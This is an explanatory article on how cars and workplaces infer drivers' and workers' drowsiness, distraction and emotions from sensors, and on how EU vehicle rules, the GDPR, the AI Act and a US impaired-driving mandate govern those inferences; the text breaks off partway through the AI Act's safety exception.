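# Safety monitoring and manipulative inference of human states: where to draw the line

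## What does it mean for a machine to infer a person's state?

State inference means estimating a person's current condition, such as drowsiness, stress or anger, from signals a device can measure. Sleep researchers did this for years with scalp electrodes. Cameras and machine learning have since extended it to cars, call centres, watches and workplaces, and the European Union now requires some kinds and forbids others.

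*It's about safety, not a peep show*, a lawyer's column for American truckers, describes driver-facing cameras as a standard part of many fleets' safety programmes (Klepper, 2026). In a delivery van, one small camera can record the driver's eyelids, gaze direction and facial movements. From those measurements, software could sound a chime when the driver starts to nod off, send the manager a weekly count of drowsy spells, or score the driver's mood at the end of each shift. It could also wait until the last hour of the route, when the driver is tired, to show an advertisement on the driver's phone. All four uses would rely on the same camera and much of the same software.

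The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, a list of worked examples for the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence), describes two systems that track the same things: body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. One measures how excited or frustrated a video gamer is, so that the maker can improve the game. The Commission counts it as emotion recognition, which puts it in the Act's high-risk class. The other detects that a driver is falling asleep, then alerts the driver or stops the vehicle. The Commission does not class it as high-risk.

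### From signal to action

All these systems follow the same steps. A sensor produces a signal, software reduces it to a feature, and a rule or trained model uses the feature to estimate the person's state. The estimate then goes to a recipient, and some action follows.

A car can infer drowsiness from its own steering rather than from a camera. An alert driver makes many tiny corrections at the wheel, while a drowsy one makes fewer small corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the technical rule on drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, gives manufacturers these signs as examples. Call-centre software uses the tone, pitch and volume of a voice. A light sensor on the skin can pick up the pulse, and scalp electrodes can record brain waves (electroencephalography, or EEG).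 Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, recalls fitting such electrodes to working train drivers. Some of them fell asleep at the controls, and in one kind of incident they passed a red signal without stopping. At those moments their alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles a second, surged.

Raw signals are too bulky and noisy to act on, so the software computes features from them. The best-known feature for drowsiness is PERCLOS, the share of time over a set period in which the eyes are mostly closed, usually at least 80%. *A Novel Neural Network Model Based on Real Mountain Road Data* computes it from video as the number of closed-eye frames divided by all frames. For example, if a camera takes 1,800 frames in a minute and the eyes are closed in 270 of them, PERCLOS is 15%.

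The measurement is mostly simple, but laboratories define it differently. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, traces the index to 1994 and finds that its definition has changed a good deal since. Some teams count an eye as closed when it is less than 20% open, while others use 25% or 30%. Some exclude quick blinks, with cut-offs from 250 to 500 milliseconds, and others count every blink. Sampling rates range from 2 to 120 readings a second.

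These choices matter when someone draws a line between "alert" and "drowsy". *Detection of Driver Drowsiness Using Wavelet Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* treats a PERCLOS of up to 30% as alert and 30% to 40% as drowsy. In *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework*, one driver's PERCLOS reached slightly more than 30% when rested and between 90% and 100% when badly fatigued. A reading just above 30% would therefore count as drowsy in the first study, though a rested driver reached it in the second. The studies could both be right, because a PERCLOS value is hard to interpret without knowing which instrument and definition produced it.

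The feature can also miss the state altogether. Abe describes a test on a closed track in which drivers went without sleep for 29 hours. PERCLOS, a measure of eye closure, rose in drivers aged 21 to 33 but did not change in those aged 50 to 65, even though the older drivers' lane-keeping got worse.

What remains of the chain is the recipient and the action, and here the four uses of the van's camera finally part company.

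| Use of the camera | Estimated state | Recipient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Drowsy now | The driver | A chime, perhaps a coffee stop |
| Reporting | Drowsy spells this week | The manager | A changed rota, or a reprimand |
| Mood scoring | Irritated, bored, content | The manager | A line in an appraisal |
| Advertising | Tired now | An advertiser | An offer at that moment |

These last links are also the cheapest to change. Fitting a new sensor to a thousand vans is expensive, whereas sending an existing estimate to someone new may take only a software update and a contract. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called secondary use, and storing an estimate makes it easier. Commercial fleet products already combine purposes to some degree. Raczon (2026) reports in *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier* that the fleet-technology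 company Teletrac Navman can now detect tiny eye movements, which give an earlier warning and "additional insights" into driver behaviour.

### Where the answers come from

Training a model to detect drowsiness requires labelled examples. Someone has to decide whether the driver was drowsy in each stretch of recorded driving, and the training process then adjusts the model until its outputs match these labels as often as possible. Nearly all such labels depend on human judgement.

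Judgements of drowsiness usually start with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A driver who feels sleepy but can stay awake without effort is at 7. Åkerstedt, who helped devise the scale, explains that its makers wanted a top step that anyone would recognise from experience, the point at which sleep becomes overpowering. People typically rate the last ten minutes, according to *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, so their answers can change from one hour to the next.

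Researchers then turn ratings into labels in different ways. For *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System*, the researchers asked the driver for a rating every ten minutes, had two trained observers rate the same driver from the driving and a video of the face, and treated the average of the three ratings as the real level. They labelled 7 and above as drowsy and 5 and below as alert. The heart-rate study took its labels from PERCLOS bands, which the researchers had set in a pilot study using subjects' KSS ratings. (They also describe a rating of 9 in roughly the words that the EU rule gives for 8, which suggests how easily the meaning of a rating can shift.) The heart-rate model therefore learned to reproduce an eyelid measure whose cut-off came from self-reports. The brain-wave study also estimated PERCLOS, so a good result there means agreement with the eyelid measure.

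Researchers disagree about how reliable drivers' reports of their own sleepiness are. The data-fusion team found that drivers often misjudge their drowsiness, so it added observers. Åkerstedt writes that in driving studies, self-rated sleepiness was by far the most sensitive sign of worsening performance. He has a stake in the rating scale, and he admits that some colleagues strongly disputed the point, but his evidence includes behaviour on real roads. Drivers who rated themselves 9 had a 25% risk of crossing a lane marking within five minutes on a rural road, and in a simulator study the first crash came at a rating of about 8. This is better support than a laboratory's impression of its own volunteers, but it comes from drivers whom a researcher had asked to rate themselves. Åkerstedt also notes that stimulation makes a sleepy person briefly more alert. Being asked for a rating is a kind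 of stimulation, so a driver alone at four in the morning may be worse off than the ratings suggest.

A mood score also needs labels, and in practice these come largely from people who tag faces or voices with emotions. These tags are much harder to check, because an irritated driver leaves no evidence as clear as a crossed lane marking.

Testing a system also requires labels, because nobody can count its errors without first deciding who was really drowsy. The EU rule on drowsiness warnings makes the driver's own KSS rating, taken about every five minutes, the default standard. Manufacturers may instead use EEG, PERCLOS or a panel of at least three sleep experts who watch video, if they show that the method is equivalent.

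Two rates summarize a system's errors. Sensitivity is the share of drowsy cases that the system detects, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP (true positives) counts drowsy cases with a warning and FN (false negatives) counts drowsy cases without one. A system that warns in 14 of 20 drowsy cases has a sensitivity of 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of alert cases in which the system wrongly gives a warning, or FP / (FP + TN), where FP (false positives) counts alert cases with a warning and TN (true negatives) counts alert cases without one. A system that warns in 10 of 200 alert cases has a false alarm rate of 5%. If an engineer lowers the PERCLOS level that sets off the chime, both rates will rise, because the system will catch more drowsy drivers and warn more alert ones.

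A single sensitivity figure can also hide that a system protects some groups less than others. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, a November 2026 report from ALFIE, an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI, tested six camera models on about 2,000 images. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men (sensitivities of 69% and 85%), a gap that its overall accuracy score did not show.

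### Two legal meanings of "biometric data"

Suppose the van's camera computes eyelid closure for whoever is in the seat, but never identifies anyone and holds no database of faces. EU law gives two answers to whether the camera processes biometric data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural traits and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The United Kingdom kept this wording after leaving the EU, as shown in *Key data protection concepts* from the ICO, the British regulator. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is almost word for word the same but leaves out the part about identification. The omission is deliberate because the Act is meant to cover systems that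 use bodily data for purposes other than establishing identity, as the Commission explains in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission lists eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG among the traits that can supply such data.

Both definitions apply only to personal data, so a properly anonymous camera would fall outside both. The van's camera is unlikely to be anonymous. It never matches a face to a name, but the employer can check the rota to see who was driving.

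Under the GDPR, the eyelid measurements are personal data but probably not biometric data. The employer still owes the driver the ordinary duties of privacy law, but not the stricter ones for special categories such as biometric data used to identify people. A record that pointed to a sleep disorder might fall under the stricter rules as health data, which *General provisions* (2022), the British copy of the GDPR's opening chapter, defines separately as data that reveal a person's health status. Under the AI Act, the same measurements are biometric data. If the software uses them to infer the driver's mood, it is an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission says that call centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices meets this definition whether or not it is meant to identify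 them.

The boundary produces some odd results. Under the draft guidelines, a program that inferred the van driver's irritation from typing rhythm would be using biometric data, but one that inferred it from the wording of the driver's messages would not.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objects in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Commission's reading overlooks Recital 14 in the Act's preamble. The recital, published on the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, says that biometric data should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's notion. Read strictly, this would exclude mood cameras that cannot identify anyone from the definition, and therefore from the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. The Commission's reading seems stronger, because the same recital says that biometric data can allow the recognition of emotions, and few mood cameras need to know whose face they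 record. However, the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.

The GDPR still gives the driver some protection if the label does not apply. The think tank's analysts cite the Budapest Bank case of 2022, which concerned emotion analysis of recorded voices. The Hungarian data protection authority treated the data as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

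### Three regimes and one van

EU rules treat state inference in three ways. They require it in new vehicles, which, according to ALFIE, have had to carry a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. They ban employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue monitoring at work, where an employer uses cameras, wearables or predictive models to find tired workers, falls between the two. The ban does not cover it because *Recital 18* of the AI Act excludes pain and fatigue from emotions, and gives systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example.

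The delivery van falls under all three. It is a new vehicle and a workplace, and its owner has good reason to want to know who is tired. Acceptable and unacceptable uses can therefore share the same sensor and most of the same signal processing, so the technology alone cannot separate them. At one end is protective detection, which is state inference that serves only to prevent a specific physical harm that the state makes more likely, as when a chime wakes a driver. At the other is exploitable inference, which is state inference in a form that lets another party, such as the advertiser, gain at the person's expense. The manager's weekly count of drowsy spells could be either. Where the line falls could depend on the kind of state, the accuracy of the estimate, how it is used, who receives it, or whether the driver consents.

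## What must a new car detect about its driver, and what may it keep?

The drowsiness and distraction warnings in the delivery van both come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which lists safety equipment that manufacturers must build into new vehicles before selling them in the EU. Article 6 names seven systems, including reversing detection and an event data recorder, which is similar to an aircraft's black box. Two of the seven, the drowsiness and distraction warnings, infer the driver's state. For drunk driving, manufacturers only have to make it easy to fit an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that can block the ignition.

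The law covers passenger vehicles from small cars to coaches, and goods vehicles from vans to heavy trucks. Each warning was first required in newly approved models, then two years later in every new vehicle, including existing models. The distraction warning became mandatory in every new vehicle on 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation. Owners of older cars do not have to add anything.

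| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| New types | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Vehicles covered | Passenger and goods vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| What the system measures | Steering and lane position | Direction of gaze |
| Active above | 70 km/h | 20 km/h |

Parliament and the Council wrote the list and a short clause on data, and left the technical details to the European Commission. The Commission wrote a separate rule for each system, and the two rules treat the driver's body quite differently.

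### Drowsiness, read from the steering

A car can meet the European Commission's drowsiness rule without a camera in the cabin. The Commission built the rule around indirect measurement, its term for judging a driver's alertness from steering and lane position. Other measures, including physiological ones, may supplement these.

The method works only where driving is monotonous. The Commission reasons that drivers mostly become drowsy on long trips at a constant speed, and that steering patterns in towns change too often for current technology to interpret. The system therefore switches on above 70 km/h and must then work between 65 and 130 km/h. It can take up to five minutes to start monitoring, and may need a further learning phase to adjust to the driver's habits. At a minimum, it has to work on a divided road with several lanes and visible markings on both sides. A manufacturer could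 thus comply with a system that is useless on a narrow country road with worn lane markings, even though Åkerstedt's figure for sleepy drivers crossing a lane marking comes from a rural road.

The car must warn the driver at a level of drowsiness equivalent to 8 or above on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where 8 means the person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. It may warn at 7, and it may display some information before that. The scale is a self-rating, which a car cannot read, so the manufacturer tests the system with at least ten people who drive while drowsy and checks whether the warning came when their sleepiness reached the threshold. Robots cannot replace these drivers because nobody knows how to program one to drive as a tired human does. The Commission set the pass mark at a level it considered "realistic and attainable", citing the immaturity of the technology.

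A threshold of 8 is late, because the first crash in the simulator study that Åkerstedt describes came at about that rating. Waiting for 8 may mean warning a driver who is already in serious danger, but warning at 7 will annoy more drivers who were coping. The rule lets manufacturers choose, and it is hard to call either choice wrong without knowing how many drivers start ignoring a chime that sounds too often.

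The rule requires the system to function "without the use of biometric information, including facial recognition, of any vehicle occupants", but the annex does not define biometric information. If the term has the GDPR's meaning, the rule bans only data that can identify someone, and a camera that measures eyelid closure would be acceptable as one of the supplementary measures. If it has the AI Act's wider meaning, eyelid closure is itself biometric, and the system could not use it. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the rule mentions facial recognition and predates the AI Act by three years. A drowsiness warning that relies on steering alone would meet this requirement under either reading.

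### Distraction, read from the eyes

To detect distraction, a car has to know where the driver's eyes are pointing, which in practice requires a camera. Steering data can't reveal that a driver is looking at a phone, at least until the car starts to drift. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026), published in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, describes in-cabin cameras and sensors as now critical to meeting the requirement. The European Commission justifies this by the size of the problem. Its *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, which was prepared ahead of the rule, estimates that road user distraction causes between 10% and 30% of European crashes. That range is very wide, but even 10% is a lot of crashes.

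The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) is the resulting rule. The technical requirements are in its first annex, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) gives in the version that the Commission adopted that July. The annex starts from a fixed point, roughly where a typical driver's eyes would be, and divides everything visible from there into three areas:

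- Area 1 takes in the roof and directions more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and the windows, with a margin of 10° around them.
- Area 3 is what remains below a plane that slopes down from the eyes at 30°. It normally includes the driver's lap and knees and the gear lever.

Only a gaze into Area 3 has to trigger a warning. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of looking there. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds in either case when something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings hampers the system. The warning must be visible and also audible or tactile, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up.

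These limits are generous. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. Oddly, a car at 49 km/h can travel further within its limit than one at 50 km/h, because the limit is still 6 seconds, in which it covers about 82 metres. Manufacturers can avoid this by applying the stricter limit at lower speeds, which the annex allows.

Whether the law requires a warning depends on where the driver looks as well as for how long. For a screen 70 cm in front of the driver, the 30° plane runs about 40 cm below eye level. A display mounted higher than that falls outside Area 3 unless the manufacturer chooses to include it, so a driver could read a long message on it and the law would not require a warning. The timer also measures only single long glances. It keeps running through very brief interruptions, such as a 50-millisecond flick of the eyes, but the law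 requires no warning for a driver who looks down for three seconds, up for one and down for three more.

In January 2023, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, wrote to the Commission and national governments to object to "weak draft rules" that did not match the gravity of the problem (ETSC, 2023). Later headlines raised the opposite concern, surveillance, so public pressure on this rule has included calls to watch drivers more closely and calls not to watch them at all.

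The annex is much clearer on privacy than the drowsiness rule is. The system must work without biometric personal data, and this time the Commission defines the term, in nearly the GDPR's words. Manufacturers may use the car's cameras, but the annex forbids "the identification of the person by the ADDW system". The system may detect that a driver has been staring at their knees for four seconds, but it may not identify the driver.

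The AI Act's wider definition very probably still covers the gaze data, so a carmaker would need to take that definition into account before inferring anything from the driver's eyes beyond the direction of their gaze.

### What the car may keep

The data clause, Article 6(3) of the 2019 Regulation, also applies to both systems. They may not continuously record or retain any data beyond what they need for their purpose "within the closed-loop system". Third parties may not have access to those data at any time, and the systems must delete the data immediately after processing.

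The Article does not define "closed loop", and the phrase means little on its own. Under the next paragraph, event data recorders must also operate on a closed-loop system, although their purpose is to store data from the moments around a collision, and national authorities can obtain those data for accident research. The law protects people from misuse of recorder data by requiring the data to be anonymised and forbidding the recorder to store anything that could identify the vehicle or its owner. For the two driver warnings, the protection comes from deleting the data and banning access to them.

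The requirement to delete data probably protects drivers more than the ban on third-party access, because the ban depends on who counts as a third party, which is not obvious. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data (the controller) is not a third party, and neither are staff acting under its authority. If the Regulation uses the same definition, a carmaker or an employer could argue that it is the controller and may therefore look at the data. Even then, a fleet manager could not obtain last week's gaze records if the system had deleted them within seconds.

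It is harder to tell whether "those data" include the system's conclusions as well as its images. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser*, a July 2026 explainer from the German news agency dpa, says that the car must delete the raw data as soon as it has issued or rejected a warning. A count of warnings is not raw data, and it is far more useful to an employer or an insurer than hours of infrared video. The clause covers "any data", which on a natural reading includes the count, and excluding the count would defeat the clause's purpose, but the text could have made this explicit.

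The car's event data recorder must be able to store the state and activation of "all its safety systems" shortly before, during and after a crash. Read literally, this might include whether a distraction warning was sounding just before the impact, which an injured party's lawyer would want to know. The data clause suggests that this is excluded. The practical risk seems small because the recorder's data may go only to authorities and only for research, but the two paragraphs are not fully consistent.

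### Other uses of the same camera

The clause's bigger limitation is that it applies to two systems but not to the camera that feeds them, and it does not mention other functions that use the same camera.

The annex's ban on identifying the driver applies to the distraction warning system itself, so a separate program could recognise the driver's face using the same images. A carmaker could therefore offer a face login that recalls each driver's seat position. It could also offer video calls, or a feature that guesses the driver's mood and picks music to match. The immediate deletion rule and the ban on third-party access would not apply to either of these two features, because they are not drowsiness or distraction warnings.

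One gap is in the Regulation itself. Article 11 requires automated vehicles to have "driver availability monitoring systems", which check that the person in the seat could take over. These systems also infer the driver's state for safety, from much the same kind of signal, but the data clause names only the other two systems. The distraction annex also lets the distraction warning switch itself off while an assistance system is steering and controlling the speed, provided that the assistance system has its own suitable driver monitoring. So when the assistance system is engaged on a motorway, the clause may no longer cover the monitoring, because the car is relying on a different system to watch the driver. Manufacturers may well handle the data from both systems in the same way, but the clause does not require them to.

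The clause also does not cover equipment that the employer adds. The built-in system should not give the van's owner the weekly count of drowsy spells, but a dashboard camera from a fleet supplier could. That camera is not part of the vehicle's type approval, and other law governs it.

In all these cases drivers must fall back on the general rules of the GDPR. *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* (Talus, 2025) gives the view of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Talus, who chairs the board, was answering a member of the European Parliament who had asked about in-car cameras and dashcams. The letter tells organisations to assess their role under the GDPR, evaluate the risks and be transparent, and refers them to existing guidelines. Talus also acknowledges that differing national requirements make full consistency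 harder to achieve. A footnote treats the distraction warning as a case where a human decides with help from a machine, so the GDPR's special rule on solely automated decisions does not apply.

A carmaker that secretly sold gaze data would be in serious trouble under the GDPR. But the GDPR relies on principles that an organisation weighs for itself, such as necessity and transparency, and it can permit storage and sharing when there is a legal basis. Article 6(3) allows no such discretion and requires the data to be deleted. This stricter rule protects drivers when the car performs the two functions that the EU made compulsory, but whatever else the manufacturer builds on them falls under the looser protection of the GDPR. The compulsory functions are the reason every new car has the camera, at a cost that experts cited by dpa estimate at €100 to €150 per vehicle.

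### The dispute of July 2026

The extension to all new vehicles drew the attention of people who had not followed the previous seven years of legislation. Carscoops' title, *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026), was typical of the tone. TechRadar's headline for *All new cars in the EU now require a camera* (Poultney, 2026) called the change the "latest privacy nightmare". In Germany, critics on social media used the slogan "Big Brother fährt mit" ("Big Brother rides along"), according to Knauth (2026) in *Automobilindustrie*.

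The German Federal Commissioner for Data Protection was less concerned. A spokesperson told dpa that the authority was satisfied with the ban on passing data to third parties and the duty to delete the data directly after processing, and that to that extent the rule meets data protection requirements. The data protection commissioners of the German states can check compliance and act against serious violations. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can spot-check vehicle types and order recalls.

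The news site that carried Knauth's report ran it under a headline saying that data protection officials had given the all-clear, which is a little stronger than what the spokesperson said. The phrase "to that extent" limits the approval to the two safeguards in the data clause, and the reported statement does not cover face logins, driver availability monitoring or employers' cameras. It also assesses the rule only as written. An inspector can hear whether a car beeps, but checking that it has really deleted data takes access to its software. The critics have a better case about the camera than about the warning, but the authority seems right about the two safeguards, and "spies" seems the wrong word for devices that discard their data and send it to nobody.

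Many drivers had a more ordinary complaint, the beeping. The dpa explainer describes cars that beep when the driver glances at the landscape, searches for a song on the touchscreen or looks back at the children. The EU rule does not require a warning for looking at the landscape, because the windows belong to Area 2, where glances are not timed, or for looking at a screen for less than 3.5 seconds. But the annex lets manufacturers add their own warning strategies and include more of the cabin in Area 3, and some evidently have. Part of the anger at Brussels was therefore about choices that carmakers had made. The same carmakers also moved heating and radio controls into touchscreen menus, so, as dpa points out, drivers have to look away from the road to use them and are then warned for doing so.

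It is still uncertain whether these systems save lives. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the Allianz Center for Technology, told dpa that field studies show they can improve where drivers look, but that nobody has yet shown that they reduce crash risk in real traffic. This is a significant weakness in the case for a compulsory camera, and it would be worse if the camera's data left the car. Drivers can turn the warnings off for a trip, but the warnings come back on the next time the car starts.

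The rule is spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that in March 2026 the parties to the UN's agreement on vehicle regulations adopted a distraction warning regulation based on the EU's, by 35 votes to none. A companion regulation on drowsiness went forward for a vote at the same session. These regulations do not automatically include the EU's data clause, which is in the 2019 Regulation and not in the technical rule used as the model. Countries that want immediate deletion will need to make sure their own law requires it.

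### The American version

The United States is not a party to that UN agreement and has its own law on driver monitoring. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in 2021, directs the Department of Transportation to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. The technology may monitor the driver's performance to identify possible impairment, detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube. If it detects impairment, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

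This last requirement makes mistakes more serious in the American system than in the European one. An American car that wrongly detects drunkenness might not move, perhaps late at night and far from home, whereas a false drowsiness warning in a European car is only an unnecessary noise. Information about drunkenness is also more sensitive, since drunk driving is a crime and a record of it would be evidence.

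Section 24220 has no data clause, though one would expect such a law to have a stricter one than the EU's. It does not limit what the car may record, how long it may keep the data or who may see them. It also does not mention deletion or forbid a manufacturer to store each detection and send it to its own servers. General privacy law is a weaker fallback than in Europe, because the United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is responsible for the standard, could add privacy conditions when it writes the rule, but Congress did not tell it to.

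Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that the government or the police could disable cars remotely. Supporters are right that the section does not require remote access and that the law describes a system that works inside the vehicle. But the section does not rule out remote access either, and it has no clause like Article 6(3) that supporters could cite to answer the fear. Such a clause would not have answered the other objection, that a car should not overrule its driver based on an estimate, because that objection concerns the car's action rather than its data.

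Attempts to stop the mandate have failed so far. In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to deny it funding. A similar amendment lost by 268 to 164 in January 2026. Opponents have also introduced a bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, to repeal the section.

Delay has done more than Congress to keep the mandate from reaching American drivers. The law called for a final rule by November 2024, but by then the agency had published only an advance notice. That notice, issued in January 2024, asked for information about the technology and discussed drowsy and distracted drivers as well as drunk ones. Carmakers will have at least two years to comply after a final rule appears. Even a rule issued at the end of 2026 would therefore not apply to new cars before the end of 2028, despite the claim that "America Is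 Next", which Carscoops made in July 2026.

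## Which inferences about feelings does EU law forbid, and why is fatigue left out?

EU vehicle law requires the delivery van to estimate whether its driver is drowsy, but the employer would break the EU's AI Act if it used the same camera to estimate whether the driver was angry. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from six months later. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

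The ban is a single sentence, so most of the detail comes from the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines explain how the European Commission reads the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### What the ban covers

The Commission breaks the ban into four conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

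1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety.

The ban covers selling as well as using, so if a software firm sold the van's owner a tool for scoring drivers' moods, both the firm and the owner would be breaking the law.

It is harder to say what counts as inferring an emotion. Article 5(1)(f) does not use the term "emotion recognition system", and unlike the Act's definition of that term, in Article 3(39), it mentions neither intentions nor biometric data. The European Commission reads both into it, so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Including intentions widens the ban a little, but requiring biometric data narrows it a lot, because the ban would then not stop an employer from running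 software over staff emails to find out who is angry. Recital 44 of the Act's preamble gives the Commission some support, because its concerns are about systems that use biometric data. But the Article's wording would cover the emails, and an employee could ask a court to apply it as written.

The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. Recital 18 gives an open-ended list of eleven examples, including happiness and contempt, and a supplier cannot escape the ban by calling its output an "angry attitude". Software may record an expression, but it may not infer feelings from it. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer may not use software that infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy with customers. This distinction is thin in practice, because a manager who receives a weekly count of smiles can draw the same conclusion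 without the software.

The "workplace" is any physical or virtual place where people carry out tasks for an employer or organisation, and the Commission expressly includes cars. The ban also protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants, so the van is a workplace even if its driver is self-employed. Educational institutions can be public or private, teach any age group, and operate online or in person.

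The Article refers to the emotions of "a natural person", which could include a shop's customers. The Commission applies it only to people who work or study in the place, or who are applying to. Its examples show how much depends on this:

| The ban applies | The ban does not apply |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | A call centre tracks its customers' anger |
| A supermarket's cameras track how happy its staff are | A supermarket's cameras look for a customer who is about to commit a robbery, without tracking staff |
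| A school requires its pupils to use a language app that reads emotions | A learner uses such an app outside any school |
| Exam software infers from the eyes that a student is anxious | Exam software follows where the student is looking |

Systems aimed at the public sometimes pick up staff as well, as when a camera that looks for aggression in a stadium crowd also films the security guards. The Commission accepts this as long as the operator takes steps to avoid screening employees and makes sure that they are not disadvantaged by it.

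### Doubtful science and unequal power

Recital 44 gives two reasons for concern about these systems. The scientific reason is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person expresses them differently at different times. The recital lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity (the same frown can accompany different feelings) and limited generalisability (a system that works on one group may fail on another). The European Commission supports this with a 2019 study by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on the difficulty of inferring emotion from facial movements.

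The other reason is unequal power. Workers and students depend on the people who would be reading their emotions. A driver can't easily refuse the camera, and if the mood score is wrong, the driver would have to convince the manager who relies on it.

More accurate systems would weaken the scientific objection but strengthen the objection about unequal power, because an employer who could really read feelings would have more of a hold over staff than one who was guessing. The ban seems to rest mainly on the objection about power, since Article 5(1)(f) contains no accuracy threshold and a supplier cannot earn an exemption by doing well in tests. Unequal power also explains why the ban covers only work and education. The science is just as doubtful in a shopping street, yet the Commission places "intelligent billboards" that respond to customers' emotions outside this ban, though the Act's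 separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation may still apply.

### Why fatigue falls outside

*Recital 18* excludes fatigue from the ban by classing it as a physical state, but it doesn't explain why, and the two reasons behind the ban only partly account for the exclusion. The scientific objection is weaker for drowsiness because researchers can check it against crossed lane markings and crashes. The objection about unequal power applies just as much to fatigue, because a driver is no freer to refuse a fatigue camera than a mood camera, and a manager can punish tiredness as easily as irritation.

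Lawmakers probably also had a practical reason to leave fatigue out. Parliament and the Council had required drowsiness warnings in new vehicles five years before they passed the AI Act, and a ban that covered fatigue would have called that requirement into question for every van and lorry. That reason doesn't show that tiredness is a different kind of state from an emotion, which the recital assumes without argument.

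The exclusion depends on the kind of state inferred, regardless of how the result is used. The recital mentions preventing accidents only in its example of professional pilots and drivers. The European Commission's list of what falls outside the ban includes systems that infer "physical states such as pain and fatigue", with no condition about purpose. The manager's weekly count of drowsy spells is therefore not an illegal inference of emotion, even if the manager uses it to cut a driver's shifts.

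A driver's lawyer could argue that the exclusion should cover only accident prevention, since the Commission's own example is a system that alerts a tired pilot or driver and suggests when to take a break. That would be a better rule, but it is hard to derive from the text because the recital introduces its example with "for example".

Some states are hard to classify. The Commission treats anxiety and boredom as emotions, and it counts software that infers pupils' interest and attention as emotion recognition. Exam software that follows a student's gaze does not count, because it infers no feeling. The van's distraction warning is closer to the exam software, since it measures only where the driver is looking and for how long. If a supplier turned the same gaze data into a daily "engagement score" for each driver, the system would be closer to the classroom software.

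This gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as fatigue detection. A camera that picks up drooping eyelids and a slack face late in a shift might be measuring tiredness, boredom or low spirits, and only the first is clearly outside the ban. The Commission's warning about "attitudes" should apply here too, so a product that reports boredom should not escape the ban by labelling it fatigue.

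### The safety exception

An employer may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets both narrowly. Medical reasons include helping an employee with autism, but therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so a bank could not infer its cashiers' emotions to prevent fraud.

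General wellbeing does not count as a medical or safety reason, so an employer may not monitor stress levels across the workplace or use AI to detect burnout or depression among its staff. Unequal power helps explain why the ban applies even though burnout and depression are health problems and an employer might want to help. An employer who learns that an employee is close to burnout could offer lighter work, but could also pass that person over for promotion, and the employee would have no way to tell which had happened.

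Stress and concentration become legitimate targets when they create a specific danger. The Commission gives the examples of dangerous machines and dangerous chemicals. Even then it attaches several conditions:

- The monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers.
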